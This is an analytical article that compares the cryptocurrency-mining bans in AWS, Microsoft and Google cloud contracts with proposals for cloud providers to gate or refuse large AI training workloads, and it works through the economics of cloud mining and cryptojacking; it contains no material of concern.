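# Cloud providers' bans on cryptocurrency mining, and whether they are a precedent for refusing AI workloads

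## Cloud contracts and the clauses on cryptocurrency mining

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud providers, all restrict customers from using their services to mine cryptocurrency. Much of what cloud contracts forbid is wrongdoing, such as fraud, spam and breaking into other people's systems. Mining is lawful in most countries, but these clauses restrict it as a kind of computing, regardless of who does it or why. They might therefore be a model for a rule under which a cloud company would refuse to run a very large AI training job, or some specific and dangerous kind of AI work, unless someone had approved it beforehand. How good a model they are depends first on what they require, and their terms vary more and have changed more often than the word "ban" suggests.

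### Renting computing power

A compute provider rents out the computers in its data centres over the internet. Amazon does this through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft through Azure and Google through Google Cloud. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of their size. A customer opens an account, chooses a type of machine and can have it running within minutes. Usually this is a virtual machine, a software partition of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer, so several customers may share one server without seeing each other's work. The provider bills for how long the machine runs, how much data it stores and how much traffic it sends.

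Cloud providers rent out machines with processors ranging from cheap general-purpose ones (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and suit both AI and some kinds of mining. A job that runs on a rented machine is called a workload, whether it hosts a website, mines a cryptocurrency or trains an AI model. The customer chooses the workload, so the provider relies on a contract that lists the ones it will not accept.

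That contract consists of several documents. At AWS the main one is the Customer Agreement, which governs access to the services. Service terms add rules, some for every product and some for a single product. An acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do. Microsoft's version binds every customer of its online services, whichever purchasing programme they used, and Microsoft can suspend the service for a violation, as the licensing consultancy SAMexpert explains in *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026).

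The three companies put their mining rules in different contract documents. AWS has its rule in the service terms, and Microsoft has its rule in the acceptable use policy. Google put its rule in the main terms of August 2020, in a list of restrictions separate from the duty to obey the acceptable use policy. Because of this placement, Google can suspend the service immediately if a customer breaks the mining rule, whereas a customer who violates the acceptable use policy ordinarily has 24 hours to correct the violation.

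Providers write these terms themselves and can change them. Under Google's 2020 terms, a material change takes effect 30 days after Google posts it, and a customer who keeps using the service has consented. In Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the part of its licence terms that contains the acceptable use policy, the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stay fixed until the next renewal. A new rule therefore reaches Microsoft's customers gradually, and they may be under different versions at the same time. Neither company needs a law or a regulator's consent to add such a rule.

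### How mining keeps a processor busy

Thousands of computers keep Bitcoin's accounts in place of a bank, and each holds a copy of the same ledger, the blockchain. They decide who adds the next batch of transactions, or block, by a contest called proof of work, and mining means taking part in that contest. The Block's *Microsoft prohibits crypto mining on online services without permission* defines mining as verifying transaction records and adding them to proof-of-work blockchains.

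A miner gathers recent transactions into a candidate block, then adds a reference to the previous block and a number it can vary, called the nonce. It runs a summary of the block through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number with no visible relation to that input. If the result is below a target set by the network, the miner publishes the block, the other computers check it almost instantly, and the miner collects newly created coins and transaction fees. If the result is too high, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Nobody knows how to work backward from the desired result to a nonce that would produce it.

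Mining takes a lot of processing power because a miner must make many tries to find a valid hash. Bitcoin's hashes are 256 bits long, so with a target T each try succeeds with a probability p of about T / 2^256, and a miner needs 1/p tries on average. If the target requires the first 40 bits to be zero, p is 2^-40 and the average is about 1.1 trillion tries. Each further zero doubles that number, and Bitcoin's real target is far lower. Because the tries are independent, a machine that makes r tries a second can expect to wait 1/(p × r) seconds for a success, no matter how many times it has already failed.

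Cryptocurrency mining has no end point, and a processor that pauses gives up chances of a reward. Miners therefore run every chip they have at full load, day and night, whereas the load on an online shop rises and falls with its customers. Bitcoin resets its difficulty target every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes, so adding hardware across the network makes each block harder to win and leaves the supply of blocks roughly unchanged. A miner's earnings depend on its share of the network's total effort.

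Bitcoin miners now use chips that can do only this one calculation, and a rented general-purpose processor cannot compete with them. Other currencies, of which Monero is the best known, use a calculation designed for ordinary processors, which makes them the natural choice for mining on a cloud account. Even then, the rent usually exceeds the value of the coins, so miners generally profit only when somebody else pays it.

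Cryptojacking is mining on machines or cloud accounts without the owner's permission. The intruder gets in with a stolen password or through faulty software, starts as many machines as the account allows, and keeps the coins, while the account holder gets the bill. Google's security team reported in September 2022 that attackers were mining in 65% of cases involving compromised cloud accounts, according to Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection*. This is a share of break-ins, so it doesn't measure how common break-ins are or how much mining paying customers do on purpose. Weiss (2023) reported that Google would reimburse customers on the premium tier of its security product for up to $1 million in costs from unauthorised mining.

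Some cryptocurrencies replace this contest with proof of stake, in which participants called validators lock up coins as a deposit. The system picks a validator at random to propose the next block, with larger deposits giving proportionally better chances, and the others vote on whether the block is valid. A validator who cheats can lose part of the deposit. Extra processing power gives no advantage and an ordinary server is enough, so for a cloud company proof of stake is a very different workload from proof of work. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, moved from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022.

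### What the three largest providers forbid

A workload-class rule is a contract term that restricts a whole kind of workload, regardless of customer or purpose. Providers have written three forms of this rule for mining.

A prior-approval rule forbids mining unless the provider has agreed to it in writing. Google's main terms contained one in August 2020, as did AWS's service terms of 8 August 2025. Microsoft introduced one on 1 December 2022, with so little publicity that the press reported it only two weeks later, in articles such as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022) and BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users* (2022).

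AWS and Microsoft have since moved to outright bans, with no way to obtain permission. AWS had done so by 11 May 2026, and Microsoft's *Product Terms* (2026) show that it had done so by 1 April 2026.

A rule may also apply only to free accounts. Google forbids mining during its free trial, and has done so since at least February 2017, when a post on the Japanese programmers' site Qiita, *GCPのFree Trialでは暗号通貨の採掘が禁止されている* (2017), quoted the clause. An earlier version of Google's main terms, dated 21 November 2019, was less strict with other customers, making unapproved mining a possible ground for suspension.

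| Provider | Key words | Scope | Date of the text | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | "to mine cryptocurrency without our prior written approval" | All services; the customer and its end users | 8 August 2025 | Written approval from AWS |
| AWS | "to mine cryptocurrency" | The same | 11 May 2026 | None stated |
| Microsoft, as quoted by BetaNews | "to mine cryptocurrency without Microsoft's prior written approval" | All online services; the customer and anyone who gains access through it | In force from 1 December 2022 | Written approval from Microsoft |
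| Microsoft | "to mine cryptocurrency" | The same | 1 April 2026 | None stated |
| Google, free trial | "to engage in mining cryptocurrency" | Free-trial accounts | 15 May 2024; a ban existed by February 2017 | None during the trial |
| Google, main terms | "cryptocurrency mining without Google's prior written approval" | An example of use that may justify suspension | 21 November 2019 | Written approval from Google |
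| Google, main terms | "to engage in cryptocurrency mining without Google's prior written approval" | All services; the customer and its end users | 31 August 2020 | Written approval from Google |
| Oracle and DigitalOcean, as reported by SiliconANGLE | Exact wording not reported | Not reported | December 2022 | Approval from the provider |

AWS bans cryptocurrency mining in clause 1.25 of its service terms, in the part that applies to all its products. At some point between August 2025 and May 2026, it deleted the words "without our prior written approval" from the end of the clause and left the rest unchanged. Neither version gives a reason. The shorter wording was still in a copy of the terms captured on 2 October 2026, according to *Prohibition on cryptocurrency mining*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. AWS has since issued a version dated 13 October,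 but ConductAtlas had not yet checked the clause against it.

Customers must also not "facilitate or allow" mining by their own end users. A firm that rents machines from AWS and lets its own clients run software on them is therefore responsible if those clients mine. The AWS learner terms contain a separate ban for people who take AWS training courses, and AWS may suspend anyone who uses the course material to mine.

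The deletion matters less for very large customers, because AWS can waive its terms for a customer it wants to keep, and its service terms allow for customers who have another agreement in place of the standard one. For everyone else, the public terms no longer include a way to ask AWS for permission.

Two clauses earlier, the same part of the document requires customers who use AWS's AI services to comply with the law and with the company's Responsible AI Policy. Whether a customer has broken that clause depends on how they used the services, while AWS can apply the mining clause once it establishes that mining took place.

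Microsoft's December 2022 rule on cryptocurrency mining covered any Microsoft-hosted service sold under a volume licensing agreement, including Azure and the business software Dynamics 365, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft bans cryptomining from its cloud services to protect customers*. It applied to paying customers and to anyone using a service through them.

The clause gave no criteria for approval, and BetaNews observed at the time that Microsoft had not revealed any. A Microsoft spokesperson did give one to The Register, a technology news site, saying that permission "may be considered for Testing and Research for security detections". SiliconANGLE reprinted those words, along with an explanation that mining can disrupt services and often accompanies fraud. The exception makes sense for people who build tools to catch cryptojackers, since they may need to run a real miner to test whether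 their tools detect it. It doesn't help customers who want the coins. So although the 2022 clause was written as a prior-approval rule, it was already close to an outright ban for commercial miners, and the later removal of the approval route changed their position very little.

It is hard to establish when Microsoft removed the wording on mining. The company publishes a running list of changes to its terms, but the entries from September 2023 to July 2024, in the edition of Microsoft (2024), and those from May 2025 to April 2026 do not mention mining. Neither does Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*, which covers September 2025 to September 2026. The removal may have fallen in a gap between those periods, but the lists are not a reliable guide, and a change of five words could easily have passed without an entry of its own. SAMexpert compared versions of the acceptable use policy and found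 that Microsoft had added three new prohibitions on 15 June 2026, on scraping, reverse engineering and getting round limits in its programming interfaces, under an entry that described the update as one "for clarity". A fourth prohibition, on replicating the functions of Microsoft's products, had entered the policy in May, but the May entry for that part of the terms mentions only automated classifiers.

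Microsoft dropped the approval route at some point between December 2022 and April 2026. That range is too wide to link the change to the one at AWS, and neither company gives a reason in its documents. The mining ban was still in Microsoft's terms in July 2026, in the same list as the new prohibitions. Microsoft has since revised the surrounding terms, most recently on 15 November 2026. Its *Summary of Changes* entry for that date lists new billing definitions and a clarification about AI output.

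Google's free-trial ban came first. It was clause 2.2 of the trial terms in 2017 and is now clause 3.2. The Qiita post describes it as natural that Google would not let people turn free processor time into bitcoin, but curious that the terms singled out mining when there are many other ways to waste a free machine. Its author guessed that enough users had tried mining to justify a clause. The current trial gives a new customer $150 of credit to spend within three months and allows no more than eight processor cores at a time. A customer who upgrades to a standard account keeps any unused credit until the three months are up. The main terms then govern mining instead of the trial terms, and the customer can at least ask for permission.

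Google tightened those main terms between 2019 and 2020. Under the November 2019 version, Google could suspend any customer whose use could harm its services or other customers, and such use "may include" mining without written approval. The clause did not oblige customers to refrain from anything. By 31 August 2020, Google had moved mining into the list of things that customers promise not to do, so a customer who mined without approval was in breach even if the mining harmed no one. Google could suspend the service for the breach alone, and the customer had to cover Google's liabilities if the mining led a third party to sue.

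Google repeats the requirement in its *Policy violations FAQ*, which states that customers need prior written approval for any cryptocurrency mining and cannot mine on a free trial. The 2026 terms of AWS and Microsoft no longer mention approval, but under both Google's FAQ and its main terms of August 2020, an ordinary customer could get permission. The FAQ does not give the grounds on which Google would grant a request, and Google has said less than Microsoft once did about whom it might approve.

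### Other providers

There is little evidence about providers other than the three hyperscalers. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2022 that Oracle and DigitalOcean (a smaller American provider popular with independent developers), "among others", also banned mining unless the provider approved it. The report is one sentence in a news story about Microsoft, and Oracle's and DigitalOcean's terms may have changed since then, as those of AWS and Microsoft have.

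ConductAtlas labels the AWS clause "common" and counts the type on 271 of the 343 platforms it tracks. That type seems to include almost any restriction on use, so the count is not evidence that four in five platforms forbid cryptocurrency mining. One of the examples ConductAtlas gives from other platforms is the telemedicine company Teladoc's ban on helping others break its rules. Another, from the AI infrastructure company Anyscale, concerns robots and "data mining tools", which gather information and are unrelated to cryptocurrency.

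### What counts as mining

None of the quoted clauses sets a numerical threshold. On AWS, mining on one processor for an hour breaches clause 1.25, just as mining on a thousand processors for a month does, whether the customer is a university, a hobbyist or a mining company. The clauses also don't define mining. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because the word has a settled meaning and few people run a proof-of-work miner unknowingly.

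It is less clear whether a mining ban covers work that supports a cryptocurrency without competing to solve anything. Google states in its FAQ that blockchain activities that are "not resource-intensive", such as proof of stake, "do not require verification", so a customer can run an Ethereum validator on Google Cloud without asking. The AWS and Microsoft clauses have no matching exemption, although running a validator is not mining in the ordinary sense of the word.

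Google's main contract terms restrict work by its kind, while the exemption in its FAQ depends on how much computing the work uses. Bitcoin mining fails both tests, and running a validator, which isn't mining and needs little computing, passes both. The tests conflict over work such as producing the cryptographic proofs that some newer blockchains use to compress their records. This work involves no mining contest, so the contract appears to permit it, but it can occupy GPUs for long periods, and the FAQ exempts only light work. The FAQ gives no figure for how much computing counts as light, so a customer who wanted to be sure would have to ask Google in writing.

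## The main views on whether mining bans are a precedent for AI

Almost nobody has written about mining bans as a precedent for AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through compute providers. It compares them with banks, airlines and telephone companies but does not mention cryptocurrency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares them with banks, and treats President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as the precedent for checks on cloud customers. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* comes closest to a comparison with mining, but it only remarks that mining Bitcoin, developing video games and running AI models all take large amounts of computing power, which is a point about hardware rather than contracts.

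People have argued instead over know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend to do, before serving them. Banks have done these checks for years. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to run them on foreign customers and report those who train large AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). Most published opinions respond to that proposal or to the order behind it, so applying them to mining clauses takes some inference. Some of the views below are held only in part, or by no one.

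### Compute providers as gatekeepers

Heim and colleagues base their argument on the cost of frontier AI, their term for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers train these models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, and many rent the chips because building such a facility is so expensive. Few companies can supply a facility of this size, and each typically serves several developers. A regulator who works through compute providers therefore deals with few firms and can ignore nearly all of their customers, who use far too little computing to matter.

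Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding for specified violations, banks keep records and block illicit transfers, and cloud companies themselves have legal duties to report child sexual abuse material. Heim and colleagues would give compute providers four roles in AI regulation:

- Securing is the protection of AI models, training data and trade secrets against theft and sabotage, with guards and locks as well as network defences.
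- Record keeping means storing high-level facts about who rented which machines and for how long. Providers need most of this for billing anyway, and after an accident it could help investigators trace a model to its developer.
- Verifying is more active. A customer might declare that it is training several small models, which would escape a rule about large ones, and the provider would compare that declaration with how the customer had actually used the chips.
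- Enforcing means restricting computing power. A provider could slow a job, cap the number of machines, switch the job off during an investigation or close the account.

A mining ban combines the last two, since the provider looks for signs of mining and then suspends the customer. Heim and colleagues want to keep them separate. A provider may have reason to act on information from outside its own checks, such as a police tip, and a violation it detects may warrant a milder response than suspension.

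They describe two ways for a provider to gain the power to refuse AI workloads. One is by contract, with the provider adding conditions on AI development and use to its terms of service in the interest of safety. Providers could enforce these conditions without waiting for a government. This is the closest anyone comes to proposing an AI version of the mining clause, though they offer no wording for it.

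The other is regulation. A government could require providers to withhold computing power from any training run above a compute threshold (a set number of arithmetic operations) until the developer shows that it has notified the government or obtained approval. This would resemble Google's prior-approval rule for mining, except that the customer would go to the government for clearance and small jobs would be exempt. If the rule requires only notice, the provider just has to confirm that the developer sent it, whereas an approval rule requires somebody to decide whether the model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the US government would need new legal powers to make providers halt training runs, and they propose an appeals process.

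The gatekeeper view has had some support in industry. Semafor reported that OpenAI, which trains its models on rented machines, and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, advocated know-your-customer checks.

The gatekeeper view does not call for outright bans. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) warned that a blanket ban on cloud access for foreign users, meant to stop them renting chips that US export controls prevent them from buying, could harm American technology leadership and would be difficult to enforce. In GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, they also advised the US government against a full restriction, arguing that a provider can monitor rented computing and restrict it at any stage. On this view, the current AWS and Microsoft clauses are therefore a poor model, and Google's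 is a better one.

Mining adds to the case because the bans don't depend on any statute. Banks and airlines screen people because the law requires it, whereas the hyperscalers wrote their mining clauses themselves, applied them to lawful customers and kept them for years. That is some evidence against the view that a cloud company must be neutral about what its customers compute. It shows that such clauses are possible, but not that they stop much mining.

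### Refusal only where the law requires it

A provider might reply that it will refuse AI workloads only when the law requires it. No organisation seems to have stated this position explicitly. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of mostly small and medium-sized cloud companies, data centres and web hosts, came closest when it urged the Commerce Department to withdraw its proposal.

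The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and so cannot know when someone is training a model. It added that even if providers could monitor workloads, they would probably lack staff who could tell whether a piece of software met the government's definition, because they are infrastructure companies. It wanted the industry to develop best practices first. If evidence later showed a need to regulate particular capabilities, it said, Commerce should write targeted rules and consult the public on them. The coalition cited with approval its members' existing programmes against fraud and abuse, and it did not say that providers should never refuse work on their own initiative.

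The full argument would be roughly that a mining clause protects the provider's own machines and revenue, for which any business may set terms, while a clause against dangerous AI would protect the public. Applying the AI clause would mean weighing a risk to the public against the value of the research, and a cloud company has neither the knowledge nor the mandate to do that. A law can define the forbidden work publicly, bind every provider in the country so that a refused customer can't go to a competitor, and let the customer appeal to a court. The airlines and banks that Heim and colleagues cite as models all act under laws of this kind.

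The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also objected to the cost of checking customers. Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which one review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. Reviews on that scale would be absurd for somebody opening a blog, but Heim and colleagues want providers to closely examine only customers renting tens of thousands of AI chips, for whom the expense would be trivial.

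A more serious difficulty is that the law may never be passed, or may not last. Biden's order gave the government no power to make a provider stop a domestic customer's training run, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A provider can adopt a contract term without waiting for a law, but the term is hardly more durable, since the provider can delete it as easily as AWS deleted the approval route from its mining clause.

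### Unwanted business and the main business

Another objection is that cloud companies ban mining because they don't want miners as customers, but they very much want AI developers. Nobody appears to have published this objection to the mining precedent, but there is good evidence for its premises.

A cloud provider loses little by refusing miners, since mining on rented machines is seldom profitable unless someone else pays for them. Providers have a stronger incentive to accept AI training. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, observed that many leading developers train and host their models with the hyperscalers, which subsidise their research through cloud credits. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing.

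Heim and colleagues concede most of this. They write that the provider and the developer have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when they are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress. They would not let a company avoid scrutiny by labelling its own training runs as internal use.

On this view, the mining clauses show only that companies will forbid what they don't want to sell. A voluntary clause on AI training would probably have broad exceptions, and the provider would have good reason to interpret it narrowly. It might not even apply to the developers of the largest models, the customers it was meant for, because they are the most likely to have negotiated their own contracts in place of the standard terms.

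The objection is strong against voluntary refusal but much weaker against a legal duty. Heim and colleagues propose to address the conflict of interest through outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, possible licences for compute providers, and limits on the partnerships that make collusion most tempting. Under such rules, a provider's own willingness to refuse customers would matter less. But the precedent for these rules is bank regulation, and mining bans add little to it. A duty to check for a government notice would also meet less resistance from providers than a duty to refuse, because they can make the sale once the developer produces the notice.

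### A private veto and the surveillance of customers

Someone could also oppose such rules because they believe the rules would work. Their concerns would be who gets to decide and what providers would have to watch.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. If all three adopted the same clause restricting AI training, a developer without its own data centre would have few other providers to turn to. Microsoft and AWS both withdrew the option of seeking approval to mine without explaining why, which is not reassuring about how they would use that power over AI developers. Refusal usually just keeps a miner out of a bad investment, but it might put an AI developer out of business, and the cloud company refusing it might sell a competing model.

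It is unclear who holds this argument against a private veto, because the published complaints are about governments. According to Allison and Triolo, some governments might be wary of letting Washington order a hyperscaler to cut off AI customers unless it was clear how Washington would decide. They also cite a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Both complaints would apply equally if the company decided for itself, and a foreign government would then have no counterpart in Washington to complain to.

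In the Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), Yaël Ossowski raised fears of surveillance with the Commerce Department. The letter argued that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it has checked everybody, so Americans would have to hand over their details too. Thousands of companies would then hold names, payment details and internet addresses that hackers could steal. The letter also objected that providers would have to notify the authorities without a court order or any suspicion of a crime, when the police can already get a warrant. It listed AI models and cryptocurrency nodes among the things that customers now run within their providers' terms. This does not conflict with the mining clauses, because a node keeps a copy of the ledger and need not mine.

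The letter was about a government mandate, but a private clause could have much the same effect. A provider that monitors customers to enforce its own terms accumulates records that a government can demand. Heim and colleagues themselves point out that the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

Other writers who favour governing AI through computing power share some of the concern. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that poorly scoped or insecure monitoring could threaten personal privacy and commercial secrets. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring on the required scale would be legally or commercially viable at all. That doubt is about inspecting what customers do with AI models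 on rented machines, which is far more intrusive than noticing that a customer has used thousands of chips for three months.

Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme would affect only a small number of large corporations, which privacy law protects less strictly than individuals, and would rely mainly on records that providers already keep. This is a fair answer for a rule with a high compute threshold, but not for one copied from the mining clauses, which have no threshold. A provider enforcing such a rule would have to monitor every customer to find those training models of any size.

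### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about facts. The most basic is about why the hyperscalers banned mining, because if they did it only to protect their machines and revenue, the bans are a precedent only for refusing AI work that threatens the same things. Evidence of a broader motive would have to come from the companies' statements and from customers they turned away even though it lost them money.

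The two sides disagree about what providers can detect, though they may be talking about different things. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers cannot monitor workloads. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, and concluded that they often already collect enough data on chips and networks to recognise a large training run. The coalition was speaking mainly for small companies and about the software that customers run, whereas the interviews were about patterns of use on large clusters. Allison and Triolo take a middle position, arguing that providers can see that a customer is using a lot of computing but would probably depend on the customer's word for how it tests its models.

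A method that recognises most training runs may still wrongly flag too many innocent customers. These false positives can take a website offline when the provider suspects mining, and could interrupt a job that costs tens of millions of dollars when it suspects unapproved AI training. Heim and colleagues accept that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider has to report its findings to a regulator. People who think the missed cases are more dangerous will tolerate more errors, and the gatekeepers and their critics disagree widely about that danger.

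Mining has a settled meaning, but nobody has found an equally settled definition of the AI work that a provider should refuse. The Commerce proposal referred to large models whose capabilities could help in cyberattacks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that this might cover a program that generates phone numbers to dial, and The Stack's *Washington demands cloud giants unmask foreign users of AI IaaS* took the wording to mean any large model. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* points out that providers need a technical definition they can measure in advance. A compute threshold meets that need, but it measures how large a model is instead of how dangerous it is.

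Evidence is least likely to settle the question of who has the authority to refuse AI workloads. The Stack reported that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, spoke of "folks we don't want accessing our cloud to train their models", though private companies own that cloud. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that her department could legally regulate dealings entirely among Americans, and the Consumer Choice Center thought parts of the plan unconstitutional. A cloud company doesn't need regulatory power to add a clause to its own contract.

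## Why providers ban mining, and whether they would turn away an AI customer

Cloud providers ban mining mostly because few miners pay their bills. The coins that a rented machine can mine are worth a small fraction of the rent. Miners who did pay would be good customers, because providers earn money when processors are busy and miners keep them busy constantly. Large AI developers do pay, and on a scale that makes it much harder to imagine a provider refusing them.

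### An hour of mining on a rented machine

Monero gives a cloud miner the best chance, because its calculation suits ordinary processors. One of the larger AWS machines has 192 AMD processor cores and costs $9.853 an hour on demand (without any commitment), according to Vantage's *c7a.metal-48xl*. The best guide to its mining speed is a smaller AMD server chip with 32 cores, which computes 33,800 hashes a second according to Kryptex's *AMD EPYC 9354 CPU*. At the same speed per core, the AWS machine would compute about 203,000. This estimate is probably too high, because chips with more cores usually run each core more slowly.

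At the start of November 2026, a Monero miner needed 823 billion tries on average to win a block, and the block paid 0.61 coins, according to WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)*, an online mining calculator. Its figures imply a price of about $609 a coin. The machine's expected earnings in an hour were therefore:

203,000 × 3,600 ÷ 823 billion × 0.61 ≈ 0.00054 coins, or 33 cents

The miner would lose $9.52 an hour. Earning one whole coin would take about 11 weeks and cost $18,200 in rent.

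AWS charges customers less if they commit for one or three years, and even less for spare "spot" machines, which it can take back at short notice. Mining loses money at all of these prices.

| How the customer rents the machine | Rent per hour | Loss per hour | Rent for each $1 of coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $9.85 | $9.52 | $30 |
| One-year commitment | $6.52 | $6.19 | $20 |
| Three-year commitment | $4.34 | $4.01 | $13 |
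| Spot | $2.56 | $2.23 | $8 |

A newer AWS machine of the same size cost $10.35 an hour in October 2026, according to Holori's *AWS c8a.48xlarge Price*. It would have to mine more than 30 times as fast as the estimate above to break even.

Monero's price varies widely, but not enough to make mining on rented machines profitable. In the year to November 2026 it ranged from $292 to $714, according to Finanzen.net's *So lohnend wäre eine Monero-Investition von vor 1 Jahr gewesen* (2026). At the same mining difficulty, the on-demand rent for each dollar of coins would be $62 at the bottom of that range and $25 at the top. CryptoPotato's *Monero (XMR) Drops 15% Daily* (2026) reports that the price fell to about $415 on 27 November after the exchange KuCoin decided to stop trading the coin. One trader quoted there has a target of $5,000. That price would just cover the rent of a spot machine if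 other miners didn't respond by adding machines, but they certainly would.

People who own their machines can still make a profit. In WhatToMine's example, a miner with slightly more computing power than the AWS machine spends 13 cents an hour on electricity and has 21 cents left, before hardware costs. A cloud customer's rent also has to cover the hardware, the building, the cooling, the staff and the provider's margin. Miners who own their machines and have cheap power compete for the same coins, which keeps the reward far below what a cloud company charges.

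An honest customer might want to mine in one case, when it has committed to a machine for three years and has to pay for it even when it is idle. Earning 33 cents an hour from mining overnight is then better than earning nothing. The bans rule this out too, but the sums are too small for many firms to care.

### Mining at someone else's expense

Mining in the cloud can be profitable if the miner doesn't pay for the computing. At $30 of computing per $1 of Monero, $100 of free credit would yield about $3. That is little for one account, but a program that opened a thousand accounts with that much credit would earn more than $3,000. Miners can also use stolen payment cards, in which case the provider finds out when the cardholder disputes the charge, after it has supplied the computing. With a hijacked account, the bill goes to a real customer, who may ask the provider to cancel it.

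The best-known estimate of the waste comes from Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, studied TeamTNT, a group (or perhaps one person) that broke into badly secured cloud systems, mostly to mine Monero. Sysdig's researchers traced about 40 coins, worth about $8,100 in April 2022, to ten of TeamTNT's wallets. They then tested many AWS machines and found a median cost of about $11,000 per coin mined. From this they estimated that the mining cost the victims $430,000, or $53 for every dollar TeamTNT made.

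Sysdig calculated the $53 by dividing the AWS rent for mining a coin by the coin's price, not by adding up victims' actual bills. TeamTNT attacked exposed databases and other software anywhere on the internet, so some victims may have owned their servers and lost electricity and speed but paid no hourly rent. The figure is higher than the $30 in the example above mainly because Monero cost about $200 in April 2022 and has roughly tripled since. Sysdig (2022) made the ratio the headline of its press release, and a security vendor has an obvious interest in reporting large losses, but the arithmetic holds up when checked against public prices.

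The ratio is much worse on free accounts. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022), also written for Sysdig, described an operation that mined on 2,000 free accounts at Heroku, 900 at Buddy and more than 30 at GitHub, a site where programmers store and test code. Its software opened the accounts automatically by controlling a web browser with simulated mouse and keyboard input, switching between network addresses and collecting the confirmation messages on its own email server. It also had tools for solving the audio puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

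A free GitHub account came with 2,000 minutes of computing a month on a small machine, which Morin valued at $15. She estimated that a miner would need several thousand such accounts to earn $137, and that the same computing would cost about $103,000 at GitHub's cheapest paid rate, or roughly $750 for each dollar earned. The $103,000 overstates GitHub's costs because it is a retail price, and it is an estimate for a hypothetical amount of mining rather than a recorded loss. Morin acknowledged that an operation of the size she found might not cost a provider much. The coins it mined were worth so little that she wondered whether it was a trial run for something bigger.

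### Why free build services cut back

GitHub and many other companies offer continuous integration, a service that builds and tests a program whenever a developer changes its code. Each job starts a fresh virtual machine and does whatever the developer specifies, so a miner can replace the tests with mining software. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* listed ten services that miners had abused this way, including GitHub, GitLab, CircleCI and Microsoft's Azure.

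The abuse grew with the price of coins. The total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. LayerCI, one of the affected services, argued in *Crypto miners are killing free CI* that this rise had made attacking free accounts a full-time job. GitLab restricted its free service in September 2020, citing "usage", and Travis CI followed two months later, citing "significant abuse".

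Docker (2021), which makes software for packaging programs, ended free use of its automatic build service on 18 June 2021, after offering it to everyone for seven years. It said miners had raised the cost of running the service and periodically slowed it down for others. The Paypers' *GitLab extends measures against crypto miners* reported that GitLab began to require a valid payment card from new free users who wanted to run jobs on its machines. According to Aqua Security, another security vendor, Microsoft stopped offering free computing on Azure DevOps, its build service.

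All of these companies could suspend miners, but suspension does little to deter someone who can use a program to open another account in minutes. So the companies made accounts harder to get or stopped giving computing away. These measures reduce the incentive to mine without anyone having to recognise it, but honest users lose a free service or have to hand over a card number. The operation that Morin described in 2022 still got past several of these measures.

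### The reasons providers give

Microsoft has explained its ban more fully than the other hyperscalers. It first barred mining on its free tier, then extended the ban to paying customers in December 2022, citing impaired services and fraud. TechRadar found the rule on a Microsoft page for firms that resell its services, among changes meant to "minimize potential fraud damage to your customers' subscriptions".

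SiliconANGLE found the part about impaired services puzzling, since Azure charges customers for the resources they use and a miner who used more would pay more. It noted that The Register suspected Microsoft was worried about unpaid bills during a slump in cryptocurrency prices. SiliconANGLE also suggested that recent scandals had made the cryptocurrency business unattractive to be associated with.

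Mining slowed Docker's service for other users, which lends some support to Microsoft's explanation. Providers can sell some machines at low prices because they expect most customers to leave them idle for much of the day, but miners, even paying ones, keep them busy. The explanation is weak when a customer rents a whole machine, as in the example above. In that case, the objection to mining must be mostly about who is doing it and who will pay.

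AWS gives no reason for its clause, while Google's 2019 wording about harm to its services and other customers comes close to Microsoft's reason.

Banning all mining makes economic sense for providers. If nearly everyone who mines in the cloud is using a stolen card, a hijacked account or free credit, then mining is good evidence of abuse, and a provider that bans it loses hardly any honest business. Microsoft would spend more on identifying the honest miners than it would earn from them. A provider can justify the ban on these grounds without deciding whether mining harms society.

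### What an AI customer is worth

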